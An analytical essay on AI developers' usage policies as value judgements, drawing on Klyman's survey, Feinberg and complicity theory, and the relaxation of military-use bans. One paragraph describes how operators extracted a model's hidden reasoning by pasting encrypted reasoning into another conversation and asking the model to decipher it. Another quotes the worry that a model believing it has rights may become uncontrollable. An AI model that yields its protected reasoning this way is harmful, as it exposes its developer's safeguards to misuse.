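# Acceptable-use policies as developers' value judgements about which work AI may perform

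## What is an acceptable-use policy, and how does it exclude kinds of work?

An acceptable-use policy, or usage policy, is a set of rules that a company publishes on what people may do with its product. The large AI developers write such rules for their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which the maker of ChatGPT put into force on 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force for the Claude models since 12 November, has no general ban on campaigning but forbids political deception, such as invented endorsements or mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. On the face of the two texts, a campaign manager may ask Claude, but not ChatGPT, to draft an honest leaflet. The same law applies to both companies, but each has made its own value judgement, one that facts and law alone do not settle, about what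 it is willing to help with.

Acceptable-use policies are older than AI. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, traces them through websites, employers, schools and public libraries, and finds the closest parallel in library rules for 3D printers, which can also make almost anything. Some libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns, sex toys and swastikas. These bans combine concerns about danger, impropriety and offence, as AI policies do.

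### Whom the rules bind

Most people encounter the rules through the terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) form a contract between the individual user and a Delaware company. Separate business terms cover firms that buy the enterprise product or use the models through the API, which lets other software call them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also apply, and they override the customer's main agreement where the two conflict.

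Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits an input, including the customers of another company's product that runs on Claude. The law firm Marks & Clerk writes in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a business with a customer-facing chatbot may therefore be exposed by what its users type, and should check whether its own terms of use deal with that.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer can't enforce its rules by closing a user's account, so it puts them into a copyright licence, as Meta did with its Llama 2 model. Klyman gives several reasons to doubt that this works: the developer can see little of what happens on other people's machines, it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model, and the developer may have no claim against somebody who got the model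 from a licensee. Companies with cautious lawyers will probably comply anyway. Other models can also adopt the same licence. More than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence, which includes Meta's list of forbidden uses.

An individual has to accept the standard terms, but a corporation or a ministry may negotiate a contract with looser ones, which the public seldom sees. When OpenAI announced its latest revision in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), it added that express permissions in existing agreements would continue to apply. Readers of the public policy therefore know the default terms but cannot tell how many customers work under different ones.

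A company can itself penalise a user who breaches its policy. Anthropic reserves the right to warn the user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. OpenAI says users may lose access or face "other penalties", and it offers an appeal. Both companies report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies. Neither lists fines. The licence for a downloadable model can also make the user financially liable, since Meta's Llama licences require the user to cover Meta against third-party claims over the user's conduct.

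### Four devices for sorting work

The bluntest way to exclude work is a universal prohibition, which applies to every user and every use. Anthropic's list includes "Engage in erotic chats", and OpenAI's includes "real money gambling". Both activities are legal in many places, but the policies prohibit them whatever safeguards the user adds. Many other entries, such as those on malware or human trafficking, only repeat what criminal law already forbids, so we learn more about the developer from the entries that go beyond the law.

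A condition allows work only if it is done in a certain way. OpenAI bars "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, credit, medicine and migration. Anthropic similarly requires a qualified person with authority to change a recommendation to review it before anyone relies or acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. If the model controls machinery that could injure someone, a person must be able to stop it at any time.

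Anthropic then waives the review for certain decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. This is itself a small value judgement, because Anthropic treats a wrongful refusal as a harm that needs a human check but apparently thinks the institution can bear the loss from a wrongful payment.

Prior approval means that the developer checks who is asking before the work starts. OpenAI forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and requires the same review for platforms that give others direct access to its models. Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for less restrictive safeguards through verification programmes.

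Last comes the negotiated exception, by which a particular customer gets permission to do what the general policy forbids. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners, after weighing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Anthropic offers certain governmental customers contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided that Anthropic judges the remaining protections adequate. So a universal prohibition is universal only until a government negotiates. The two clauses differ in an important respect. OpenAI writes a floor into its policy for national security and law enforcement customers, who must keep human judgement over the use of force and may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale monitoring of a country's own population. Anthropic's clause names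 no such floor and rests on the company's judgement. (Anthropic may well insist on a floor in the contracts themselves.)

All four devices depend on how the drafter describes the work. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed all law enforcement applications among its prohibited business uses, except for a few permitted to American agencies, such as call-centre support and accounting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) still sorted its rules by who could use the products and for what purposes. In the current text, Anthropic emphasises how people use the products and says it does not categorically ban any industry. It now judges the task rather than the trade, so a missile manufacturer may presumably use Claude for payroll but not for fire control. The rules still exclude much of the work in some trades. A police force, for example, may use Claude for legal research but not to suggest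 whom to investigate, charge or arrest.

### Neighbouring documents

A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a model, while a model behaviour specification describes how the developer wants the model itself to respond. The two do not cover all the same things. Klyman notes that many developers train their models to be polite, but none of them punishes a user for generating something rude. A model also cannot check whether a licensed doctor read its answer before the patient did, so a rule on human review has to bind the user. A refusal does not prove misconduct, and Anthropic tells users that running into an automatic block does not by itself indicate a violation.

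Companies also publish statements of principle and sign contracts with governments. A value can appear in one of these documents but not another, or carry different force in each. For example, in February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the use of its models in classified systems, and it named mass domestic surveillance first among three "red lines", uses it would refuse. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the company had offered the public no proof that the contract contained the limits OpenAI described.

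In a June reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) distinguished its usage policies from its standards for model behaviour and said that both covered mass domestic surveillance. It said the usage policies did so through their ban on illegal activity, but a government whose laws permit the monitoring could argue that this ban does not apply. In a separate statement of principles on national security partnerships, OpenAI said more plainly that it will not support the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. It did not add those principles to the usage policy, which customers must follow, until the revision announced in October 2026.

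### Klyman's survey of thirty developers

Two companies are too few to show how common such judgements are. Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, made what appears to be the first systematic survey of the policies that developers attach to foundation models, the large models that people can adapt to many tasks. He looked for binding rules in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any document these referred to. By April 2024 his survey covered 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States. Twelve of the 30 released their main model's weights.

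Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct prohibited use, which gave him 127 categories. On a second pass, he scored a developer 1 for a category if its policy named that use in nearly identical words, and 0 otherwise. The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it measures wording, so a developer that forbids everything illegal in a single sentence scores low, however strict it may be in practice.

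All 30 developers prohibited content that breaks the law. In addition, 26 named misinformation or disinformation and 26 named harassment or abuse, while privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21 policies. Klyman suggests that because more developers named misinformation than child sexual abuse material, some may be responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. This inference is weak because child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so the nine developers who did not name it had in effect banned it by prohibiting illegal content. Misinformation is mostly lawful, so a developer who wants to exclude it has to name it.

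The policies agreed much less about uses that the law does not already prohibit. Nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted political content, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only seven developers named weapons, and only seven named surveillance. Some banned sexual content broadly, while Meta and the French company Mistral banned only prostitution and sexual violence. Two of the three Chinese developers forbade users to damage the honour and interests of the state, following their government's published requirements. The number of prohibited uses ranged from six at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi to 69 at Anthropic.

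Klyman compared policies in pairs by calculating the share of the 127 categories on which two developers had the same mark. Anthropic's policy matched those of the other developers on Amazon's cloud service in fewer than 60 per cent of categories, so Amazon would have to enforce several quite different sets of rules for the models it distributes. The measure counts a category that neither policy mentions as agreement, so two very short policies look alike even if their few rules differ. Low agreement is more informative, because it occurs only when one policy names categories that the other leaves out.

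Klyman found little to report on enforcement. Of 14 developers whose disclosures he cites, ten gave some general account of how they enforced their rules, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Developers with open weights listed more prohibitions on average than the others (24.5 against 20), and Klyman suggested as one explanation that a ban is less of a burden when nobody can enforce it. The gap is weak evidence, since both groups had spreads of more than 13, but the reasoning is sound. A long list of prohibitions is easy to write, so it is little evidence of what a company will actually turn away.

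### What has changed since 2024

Klyman's counts are now a historical baseline, since policies have changed. Anthropic no longer restricts political content as such. Neowin, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the company had replaced its blanket ban with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, and Marks & Clerk note that the 2026 revision also dropped the restriction on personalised voter targeting. In 2024 Klyman could only suppose that a developer might make an exception for an arms manufacturer through a custom contract, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both state in their policies that they may relax the rules for selected customers.

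The rules have also changed as models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review for high-stakes "decisions". The 2026 version uses "actions" instead, which OpenAI defines to include transactions and submissions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its revision as clarification for models that do longer and more independent work, but it also adds the controls on machinery and a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards the models themselves. None of Klyman's headline categories covers harm to the model.

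OpenAI keeps a dated changelog at the foot of its policy, with 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026, which shows the company relying less on one of the four devices, prior approval. In 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements and made clear that it would not allow tweet generators. In October 2022 it let developers go ahead without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. Prior approval was once the normal way to get access, but it now applies only to a few kinds of customer and use.

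The changelog is a less reliable guide to what changed. In the entry for 10 January 2024, OpenAI recorded only that it had made the policy clearer and added guidance for particular services. According to press reports that Klyman cites, the company deleted the line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses that month.

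## When does a rule on use express a moral judgement?

Developers seldom give reasons for their prohibitions. OpenAI gives none for its ban on gambling, nor does Anthropic for its ban on erotic chats. Readers have to infer from other evidence whether the two companies think these activities are wrong, because a company may forbid something only to satisfy its payment provider.

### Reasons for a prohibition

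Legal duty is the plainest reason for a rule on use other than moral judgement. A developer has to keep child sexual abuse material off its service, whatever its staff believe. Sometimes the duty falls mainly on the customer, and the developer repeats it in its policy. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI updates usage policies*, connects OpenAI's rule that a licensed professional must be involved in tailored legal or medical advice with new state laws, such as a California act on AI-generated messages to patients.

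A developer may also fear liability for harm that a user does. Contracts shift part of this risk. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement for businesses requires the customer to cover OpenAI against other people's claims when the customer breaks the agreement. OpenAI's consumer terms limit what it owes a user to the greater of the past year's fees or $100. But an injured person who agreed to neither document can still sue, so a developer may think it safer to ban a use than to rely on contracts.

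Commercial interest can produce bans that look odd. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), which govern what merchants may sell through ChatGPT, exclude cruise tickets, timeshares and charter flights. The company explains that payment networks commonly restrict such businesses, and that these kinds of travel carry a high risk of chargebacks, where the buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller. The ban presumably doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI considers cruises immoral. Concern for reputation is harder to document as a motive, since companies don't write that they ban something to avoid embarrassment.

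A rule can also reflect doubt about the model's reliability rather than a moral judgement. OpenAI forbids consumers to use output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, such as hiring or lending, and it places this rule under the heading "Accuracy". This reason for the rule should weaken as models become more accurate.

A developer's objection to a use is moral if it thinks that helping would be wrong even if the work were lawful, profitable and unnoticed, and the model did it flawlessly. In practice, moral reasons overlap with other reasons. A company that prohibits a use because it fears public outrage is acting on the public's moral judgement, even if it has made none of its own, and a rule adopted for sincere moral reasons can also increase sales.

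### Feinberg's four grounds

"Moral objection" is still too coarse, since people object to things for different reasons. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg sorted these reasons in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–88), and gave each of them a volume:

1. Harm to others, by which he meant a wrongful setback to another person's interests.
2. Offence to others, such as disgust or shame. It counts for less than harm, and for less still if unwilling people can easily avoid it.
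3. Harm to oneself. Legal paternalism is the doctrine that preventing such harm is always a good reason for a prohibition.
4. Harmless wrongdoing. Legal moralists hold that the state may forbid an act because it is immoral, even if it harms and offends nobody.

Feinberg, in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, used "liberalism" to mean the view that only harm and offence to others can justify a criminal prohibition, and he defended a version of it. He rejected paternalism where a person chooses voluntarily enough, as Richard Arneson notes in *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* (2005). That leaves room to restrain somebody who is deceived, confused or addicted. Even the moralist Patrick Devlin, a British judge quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, thought that lawmakers must balance conflicting values case by case, so that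 immorality alone will often not justify a criminal law.

Several grounds may support the same ban, and advocates don't always cite the one that motivates them. College of Charleston's *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of teaching notes on Feinberg, points out that almost everyone accepts the harm principle and finds the others more controversial. People who want to ban something therefore try to argue that it causes harm, even when this is unlikely. So a heading in a usage policy may not reveal the real ground for a rule. OpenAI puts gambling under "Protect people", but it would probably have chosen a similar heading if its real ground had been distaste.

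Feinberg wrote about the state, which can imprison people. OpenAI can close an account, but the user can still gamble elsewhere. A supplier therefore needs less justification than a legislature, and may act on grounds that Feinberg denied to the criminal law. A publisher that turns down pornography because its editors find it degrading wrongs nobody. The comparison with a publisher is weaker when only a few companies sell the product. If they all refuse the same work, the customer is not much better off than under a legal ban, and voters have had no say in the decision.

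Companies also restrict use on grounds that Feinberg's scheme doesn't include. OpenAI's consumer terms let it end a user's access if the use could harm OpenAI itself. We would call a legislature corrupt if it banned conduct because the conduct cost the legislators money, but we expect a firm to look after its own interests.

### Complicity and integrity

The most important difference between a supplier and a lawmaker is that the supplier takes part in the work. A company that declines to run a betting product is deciding what it will do itself, whereas a law against gambling interferes with what other people do. The company can therefore appeal to complicity, which is moral responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits with one's help.

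Lepora (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong committed by someone else. It comes in degrees, depending for example on how close the contribution was to the wrong, how often it happened and whether it could be reversed. Chiara Lepora worked this out with the philosopher Robert Goodin. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, insist that the many ways of being mixed up in other people's wrongdoing are not morally on a par. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, condenses their account of blame into a formula:

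CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame the helper deserves. BF stands for the badness of the main wrong, CF for the size of the helper's contribution, and SP for how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. RF is the helper's responsibility, which depends on acting voluntarily and on knowledge. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but RF is zero and so is the blame. A supplier who only wants to be paid has no shared purpose, so the second term, which contains SP, is zero, but the first can still be large. Badness can't be measured in units, and the formula is useful mainly because it shows which factors can cancel the blame and which can't.

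On Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's account, it takes very little to be complicit. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, explains that a complicit person "has a case to answer" and must justify the choice. The justification may succeed. A developer could admit that selling a general-purpose model contributes to some wrongs, and argue that the good uses outweigh them.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz sets a stricter condition for holding a helper accountable. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. His leading example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which more than a thousand bombers took part. The city would have burned much the same if any one crew had been absent, yet it seems absurd to conclude that no airman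 was accountable. Kutz holds the airmen accountable because each meant to do his part in the raid.

The two accounts differ on how far an ordinary AI supplier is complicit in what its customers do. A developer that adapts a model to a customer's weapon system intends to do its part in the customer's project, so Kutz's principle readily applies to it. A developer with millions of users knows that some of them will write fraudulent letters, but it does not intend to take part in fraud. Lepora and Goodin can still find some complicity there, because they require only knowledge and contribution, but Kutz's principle gives much less support for that conclusion. The difference in intent may be why custom contracts trouble people more than open sales do, even when the software is the same.

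Bernard Williams made a related argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that researches them. An older colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another man, who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer treats George as only a channel between other people's projects and their results, and ignores that each of us is specially responsible for what we do. George's integrity consists in acting from the convictions he most deeply identifies with.

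A company has no convictions in this sense, but its founders, and the employees who joined because of its declared purpose, can reasonably ask not to spend their working lives on something they think wrong. The argument from integrity is probably best understood as applying to them, and it weakens if the staff do not share the view that management writes into the policy.

### "Someone else will supply it"

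George's colleague was making the commonest reply to any refusal. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. If this company refuses the work, another supplier will do it.
2. The substitute will do it about as well, as soon and as cheaply.
3. The refusal will have no other good effects.
4. A company has a moral reason to refuse only if its refusal makes the outcome better.

If all four are true, the company has no moral reason to refuse.

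Whether another supplier will step in depends on the work. Few of the policies in Klyman's survey named weapons or surveillance, so on paper a customer had many other suppliers, though a developer whose policy does not mention weapons may still refuse to help build them. The premise that someone else will do the work is also partly self-fulfilling, because it holds only as long as other companies reason the same way. If every developer in a small market refused, the customer would have no supplier.

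The second premise is weaker for difficult tasks. Nearly any modern model can write a passable erotic story, so a refusal delays the reader by only a few minutes. But a customer who needs the best available model for a complicated operation may have only two or three alternatives, and could lose months or have to settle for a worse model. A delay can also matter a good deal to the people affected by the operation.

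Refusing can have other effects, good or bad. A public refusal may embarrass competitors into refusing too, or prompt a legislature to act. It may also make matters worse by sending the work to a supplier with fewer safeguards, as with George's zealous replacement.

Kutz and Williams both deny the fourth premise, and it does seem to prove too much. A dealer in stolen goods may well be right that the thief would otherwise have gone to another dealer, but we don't excuse the dealer for that reason. A consequentialist can fairly reply that we punish the dealer because a general rule against handling stolen goods has good effects. But this reply doesn't excuse the AI supplier, because a general practice of refusing to assist wrongs may have good effects too.

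So the reply somewhat weakens a refusal meant to prevent harm, if its factual premises hold, but it does much less to weaken a refusal based on complicity. Integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences, however. Williams gave a second example in which Jim, a traveller in South America, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, a captain's men will shoot all twenty. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. If a company knew that its refusal would leave a dangerous task to someone careless and lead to deaths, refusing in order to avoid complicity would look self-indulgent.

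### Four tests

We can compare a clause with what we would expect if it had a moral basis, although we can't know its drafters' motives directly.

Legal duty is enough to explain a rule that goes no further than the law. A rule that goes further than one country's law may still exist to comply with another's, since a company that sells worldwide may find it cheapest to follow the strictest law everywhere.

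A rule on use is more likely to express a moral judgement if it costs the company revenue, because someone who gives up money for a principle probably holds it. Lost revenue is weaker evidence when the sum is small. The motive may also be commercial, since a company may give up a few disreputable customers to keep many respectable ones.

A developer's exemptions from a rule tend to reflect its real reason for making it. A developer worried about incompetence will exempt experts, and one worried about competition will exempt customers who do not compete with it. If a developer thinks an act is wrong in itself, it should exempt nobody, however much they pay.

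Finally, if a company keeps a ban after its stated reason no longer applies, or had the ban for years before giving that reason, then the ban had some other basis.

### Training rival models

OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train rival models goes beyond what general law requires, because it is a contract term. OpenAI assigns users whatever rights it has in the output, so they own text that they may not use to train a rival model. But the ban does poorly on the other tests of whether a rule is moral.

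OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models is more than three years older than its moral justification. OpenAI (2023) already included the ban in its terms of March 2023, and OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) repeated it that August. Neither clause gave a safety reason. OpenAI supplied one in the usage policy it announced in October 2026: training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without the safeguards that should go with them.

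The reason doesn't fit the rule very well either. The ban covers only models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own, but if the danger is capability without safeguards, it shouldn't matter whether the new model competes with ChatGPT. As written, the rule prohibits a rival with excellent safeguards and may allow a dangerous model built for a purpose that OpenAI does not serve.

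The exemptions also suggest that the ban is meant to protect a business. Under the Services Agreement of 2025, a customer could use output to build a model that mainly classifies or organises data, provided that the customer didn't distribute or sell it to others. The customer could also use output to customise OpenAI's models through its paid services. Neither exemption required the customer to show that the new model was safe. The ban may lose OpenAI some sales to rivals, but it protects far more revenue than that.

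According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract "protected reasoning", the hidden record of how a model works through a problem. It counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 accounts on 24 and 25 July, and later found a related group of over 15,000 users. The operators got the model to reveal the hidden text without breaking OpenAI's encryption, in some cases by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model to decipher it. OpenAI shared its findings with other developers and government bodies.

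An episode like this would alarm a company that cared only about safety as much as one that cared only about its trade secrets. It explains why OpenAI tightened its rules in October, and in particular why it now bans the extraction of protected reasoning, but not why OpenAI adopted a ban in 2023. That earlier ban more likely began with commercial interest, with a real safety concern added later. Anthropic has a broader rule, against training any AI model on its outputs without permission. It places this rule more candidly, between payment fraud and unauthorised resale under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform".

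### Gambling and erotic chats

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's gambling ban expresses a moral judgement. The ban is stricter than the law wherever the state licenses bookmakers and casinos, and it must cost OpenAI an unknown amount of business. OpenAI names no exemption for gambling, and its general power to grant exceptions is for uses "beneficial to society", which a casino would find it hard to claim.

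A neighbouring entry in the same list is revealing. OpenAI forbids tools that give tailored professional advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. With a lawyer or doctor in place the objection goes away, but a licensed bookmaker gets no such relief. If OpenAI were worried only about illegal gambling, it could have banned unlicensed gambling. (A flat ban does save it the trouble of checking licences in dozens of jurisdictions.)

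Payment networks don't seem to fully explain the restriction on gambling. OpenAI's commerce rules bar merchants from selling alcohol, tobacco and bets, but its usage policy doesn't mention alcohol or tobacco. A wine merchant may therefore use ChatGPT to write tasting notes, while a sportsbook apparently may not use it to set odds, even though neither use involves a payment through OpenAI's shopping features.

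If the heading "Protect people" is sincere, the ban on gambling is based partly on harm to others, since gamblers' families suffer from their losses, and partly on harm to gamblers themselves. Feinberg could accept some restraint on addicts, whose choices are not fully voluntary. But the ban applies equally to someone who bets five pounds on a horse once a year. OpenAI is also not consistently paternalistic about money, as it does not ban speculation in shares and only requires human review of high-stakes financial actions. Since it gives no more specific reason for the ban, we can't ask what would happen if that reason no longer applied. A protective judgement probably plays some part, alongside gambling's poor reputation and the difficulty of telling lawful operators from unlawful ones.

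Anthropic's ban on erotic chats also goes beyond the law in many countries, turns away paying adults and names no exempt group. Anthropic gives no reason for it in the policy, but the likely ones are protecting children, protecting real people's likenesses and avoiding offence. As written, the ban would still apply if age checks worked perfectly, the characters were invented adults and only the person who requested the text saw it, although none of those reasons would then hold.

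Complicity can't supply the missing reason, because a supplier can only be complicit in a wrong, and whether a private erotic chat is wrong is the question at issue. Preventing harm is not a convincing aim either, since adults can easily find such material elsewhere. That leaves a worry about users who become dependent on such chats, a belief that the work is degrading or unbecoming, and a wish to look respectable to corporate customers. The first two are value judgements and the third is a business reason, and we can't tell from the clause which of them are behind it.

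### Cruelty towards models

Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" is the newest of these clauses and the strongest candidate for a moral rule. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes the company as saying the ban is for extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on the models remain permitted. Anthropic did not immediately answer when CBS News asked what counts as abusive or cruel (*Anthropic bans "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*).

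No general law forbids cruelty to chatbots, so legal duty cannot explain the clause. Its exemptions resemble those in animal cruelty laws, which typically forbid unnecessary suffering but allow some for purposes such as medical research. One might write such a rule for beings whose interests matter, but less than ours.

Anthropic's stated reason is also explicitly moral, though tentative. In August 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It said at the time that it was "highly uncertain" about the models' moral status and was looking for "low-cost interventions" in case their welfare matters, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* Anthropic says that ending the conversation will remain the main way it enforces the new ban.

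The revenue test is hard to apply here because the precaution is "low-cost". Very few customers probably want to pay for pointless cruelty to a chatbot, so Anthropic gives up almost nothing, and the clause is poor evidence of how much it would sacrifice for its models. But a low-cost precaution is also what one would expect from a developer that thinks the risk is real but small.

There were other motives too. Storyboard18's *Anthropic's Claude AI to terminate abusive chats in new safeguard* (2025) reported that Anthropic also connected the feature with alignment and safety, its efforts to make models behave as intended. Reputation may have played a part in 2026. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) links the clause to a viral "AI torture chamber", in which someone used a research finding about a "pain axis" in AI models to make chatbots produce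 desperate pleas. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the incident. Hindustan Times suggests a more cynical motive, that companies want the law to treat AI as conscious so that they can blame the AI for what it does. It offers no evidence that Anthropic reasons this way, and Anthropic's contracts already make users responsible for what their agents do.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, objects to the thinking behind such measures. In an essay quoted by CBS News, he accuses Anthropic of "training Claude that it may be conscious" and argues that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He runs a competing business, but his objection deserves an answer on its merits because, if he is right, a precaution that Anthropic thinks has little downside could do serious harm. The objection applies more strongly to how Anthropic trains Claude than to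 a rule about how customers behave.

Which of Feinberg's grounds the clause falls under depends on whether Claude can suffer, which nobody has established. If it can, the rule prevents harm to others in the ordinary sense. If it can't, cruelty to Claude is at most harmless wrongdoing, or a bad habit that the user may carry over to people. If Anthropic became confident that its models have no welfare, the main reason it gives for the ban would be gone, and we could see whether the company repealed it.

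## How did bans on military work turn into conditional permission?

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of ChatGPT for "military and warfare" purposes. By July 2026, OpenAI had published principles under which it may support offensive military operations. Anthropic, Meta and Google also relaxed their rules during this period, though they began with different rules and changed them in different ways.

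### OpenAI's deletion of January 2024

OpenAI's old policy barred activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported that the company dropped "military and warfare" when it rewrote the whole page. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. Screenshots of both versions in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* show the same change.

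An army's payroll clerks, translators and procurement officers all do military work, but none of them develops or uses a weapon. As The Intercept pointed out, ChatGPT could not steer a drone or fire a missile, but it could write code and process orders for the people who did. So OpenAI deleted the only words that had prohibited most of the military work ChatGPT could help with.

Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, first said the company made the change because it wanted clear, universal principles that ordinary users could remember and apply. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He later wrote in an email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to make discussions about such work possible.

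OpenAI's claim that it changed the wording for clarity is hard to believe, since "military and warfare" was clearer than anything that replaced it. Its work with DARPA is a better explanation, because a ban on military use would on its face have covered software made for a Pentagon agency. But OpenAI could have solved that problem with an exception for defensive cybersecurity.

The Intercept also asked experts about the new wording. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, thought the company had put legal compliance ahead of safety. She said that much weapons development is lawful, and that using models that invent facts would make military operations less precise and lead to more civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the language vague and the timing striking,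 given the use of AI systems "in the targeting of civilians in Gaza". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suspected that naming only weapons left OpenAI free to support other parts of a military operation. She thought it would be disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command and control systems around it.

Suchman's objection has held up best, because she identified the gap that later allowed military work. Khlaaf somewhat overstated how far the new policy had moved towards requiring only legality, since it still prohibited lawful weapons work. Her worry about accuracy depends on how good the models are.

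It is unclear how much the old ban restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and American military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Deleting the ban may partly have brought the policy into line with practice.

OpenAI described its intended military work more fully in October 2024, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. OpenAI (2024) named its work with DARPA and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and suggested it might also help with logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Its product policy and national security teams would review every proposed use. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, to improve systems that detect and counter hostile drones. OpenAI presented this as protecting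 soldiers from attack, but a device that shoots down drones is a weapon, and OpenAI's policy forbade users to develop or use weapons, whether for attack or defence.

### Exceptions for chosen governments

Anthropic never banned military customers as such. Its September 2023 policy barred uses involving weapons and "battlefield management applications", software commanders use to follow and direct a battle. The policy listed battlefield management with facial recognition and predictive policing as a way of covertly tracking individuals, and the current policy still treats it as tracking people without their consent.

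A rule about surveillance is a strange place to restrict battlefield software, because soldiers never consent to the enemy tracking them, and most people who object to such software object to the killing. The drafters apparently had surveillance in mind more than war. They weren't hostile to armed forces either, since Anthropic had also forbidden users to interfere with the operation of military bases by June 2024.

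The June 2024 policy contained the clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for certain governmental customers, and its wording has not changed since. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained that the clause would let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and give early warning of military activities. Analysts doing this work would often need to study people's communications without their consent, which the general policy forbids. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example, although the clause is much wider than that.

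In November 2024, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use its Llama models, even though the licence forbade military use, warfare and espionage. Meta kept the ban for everyone else. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use.

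The Chinese case gave Meta a fairly good argument for relaxing its ban. The licence could not stop a foreign army, so in practice the ban restrained the Pentagon's suppliers and hardly anyone else. One could also conclude that Meta should not have published the weights.

### Google's deletion of February 2025

Google's rules bound the company itself rather than its customers. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google adopted principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

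Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. It explained the change in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of its DeepMind laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention the deletion. Three Democratic senators complained about this omission in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) and asked for the company's reasons. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson only pointed to the blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

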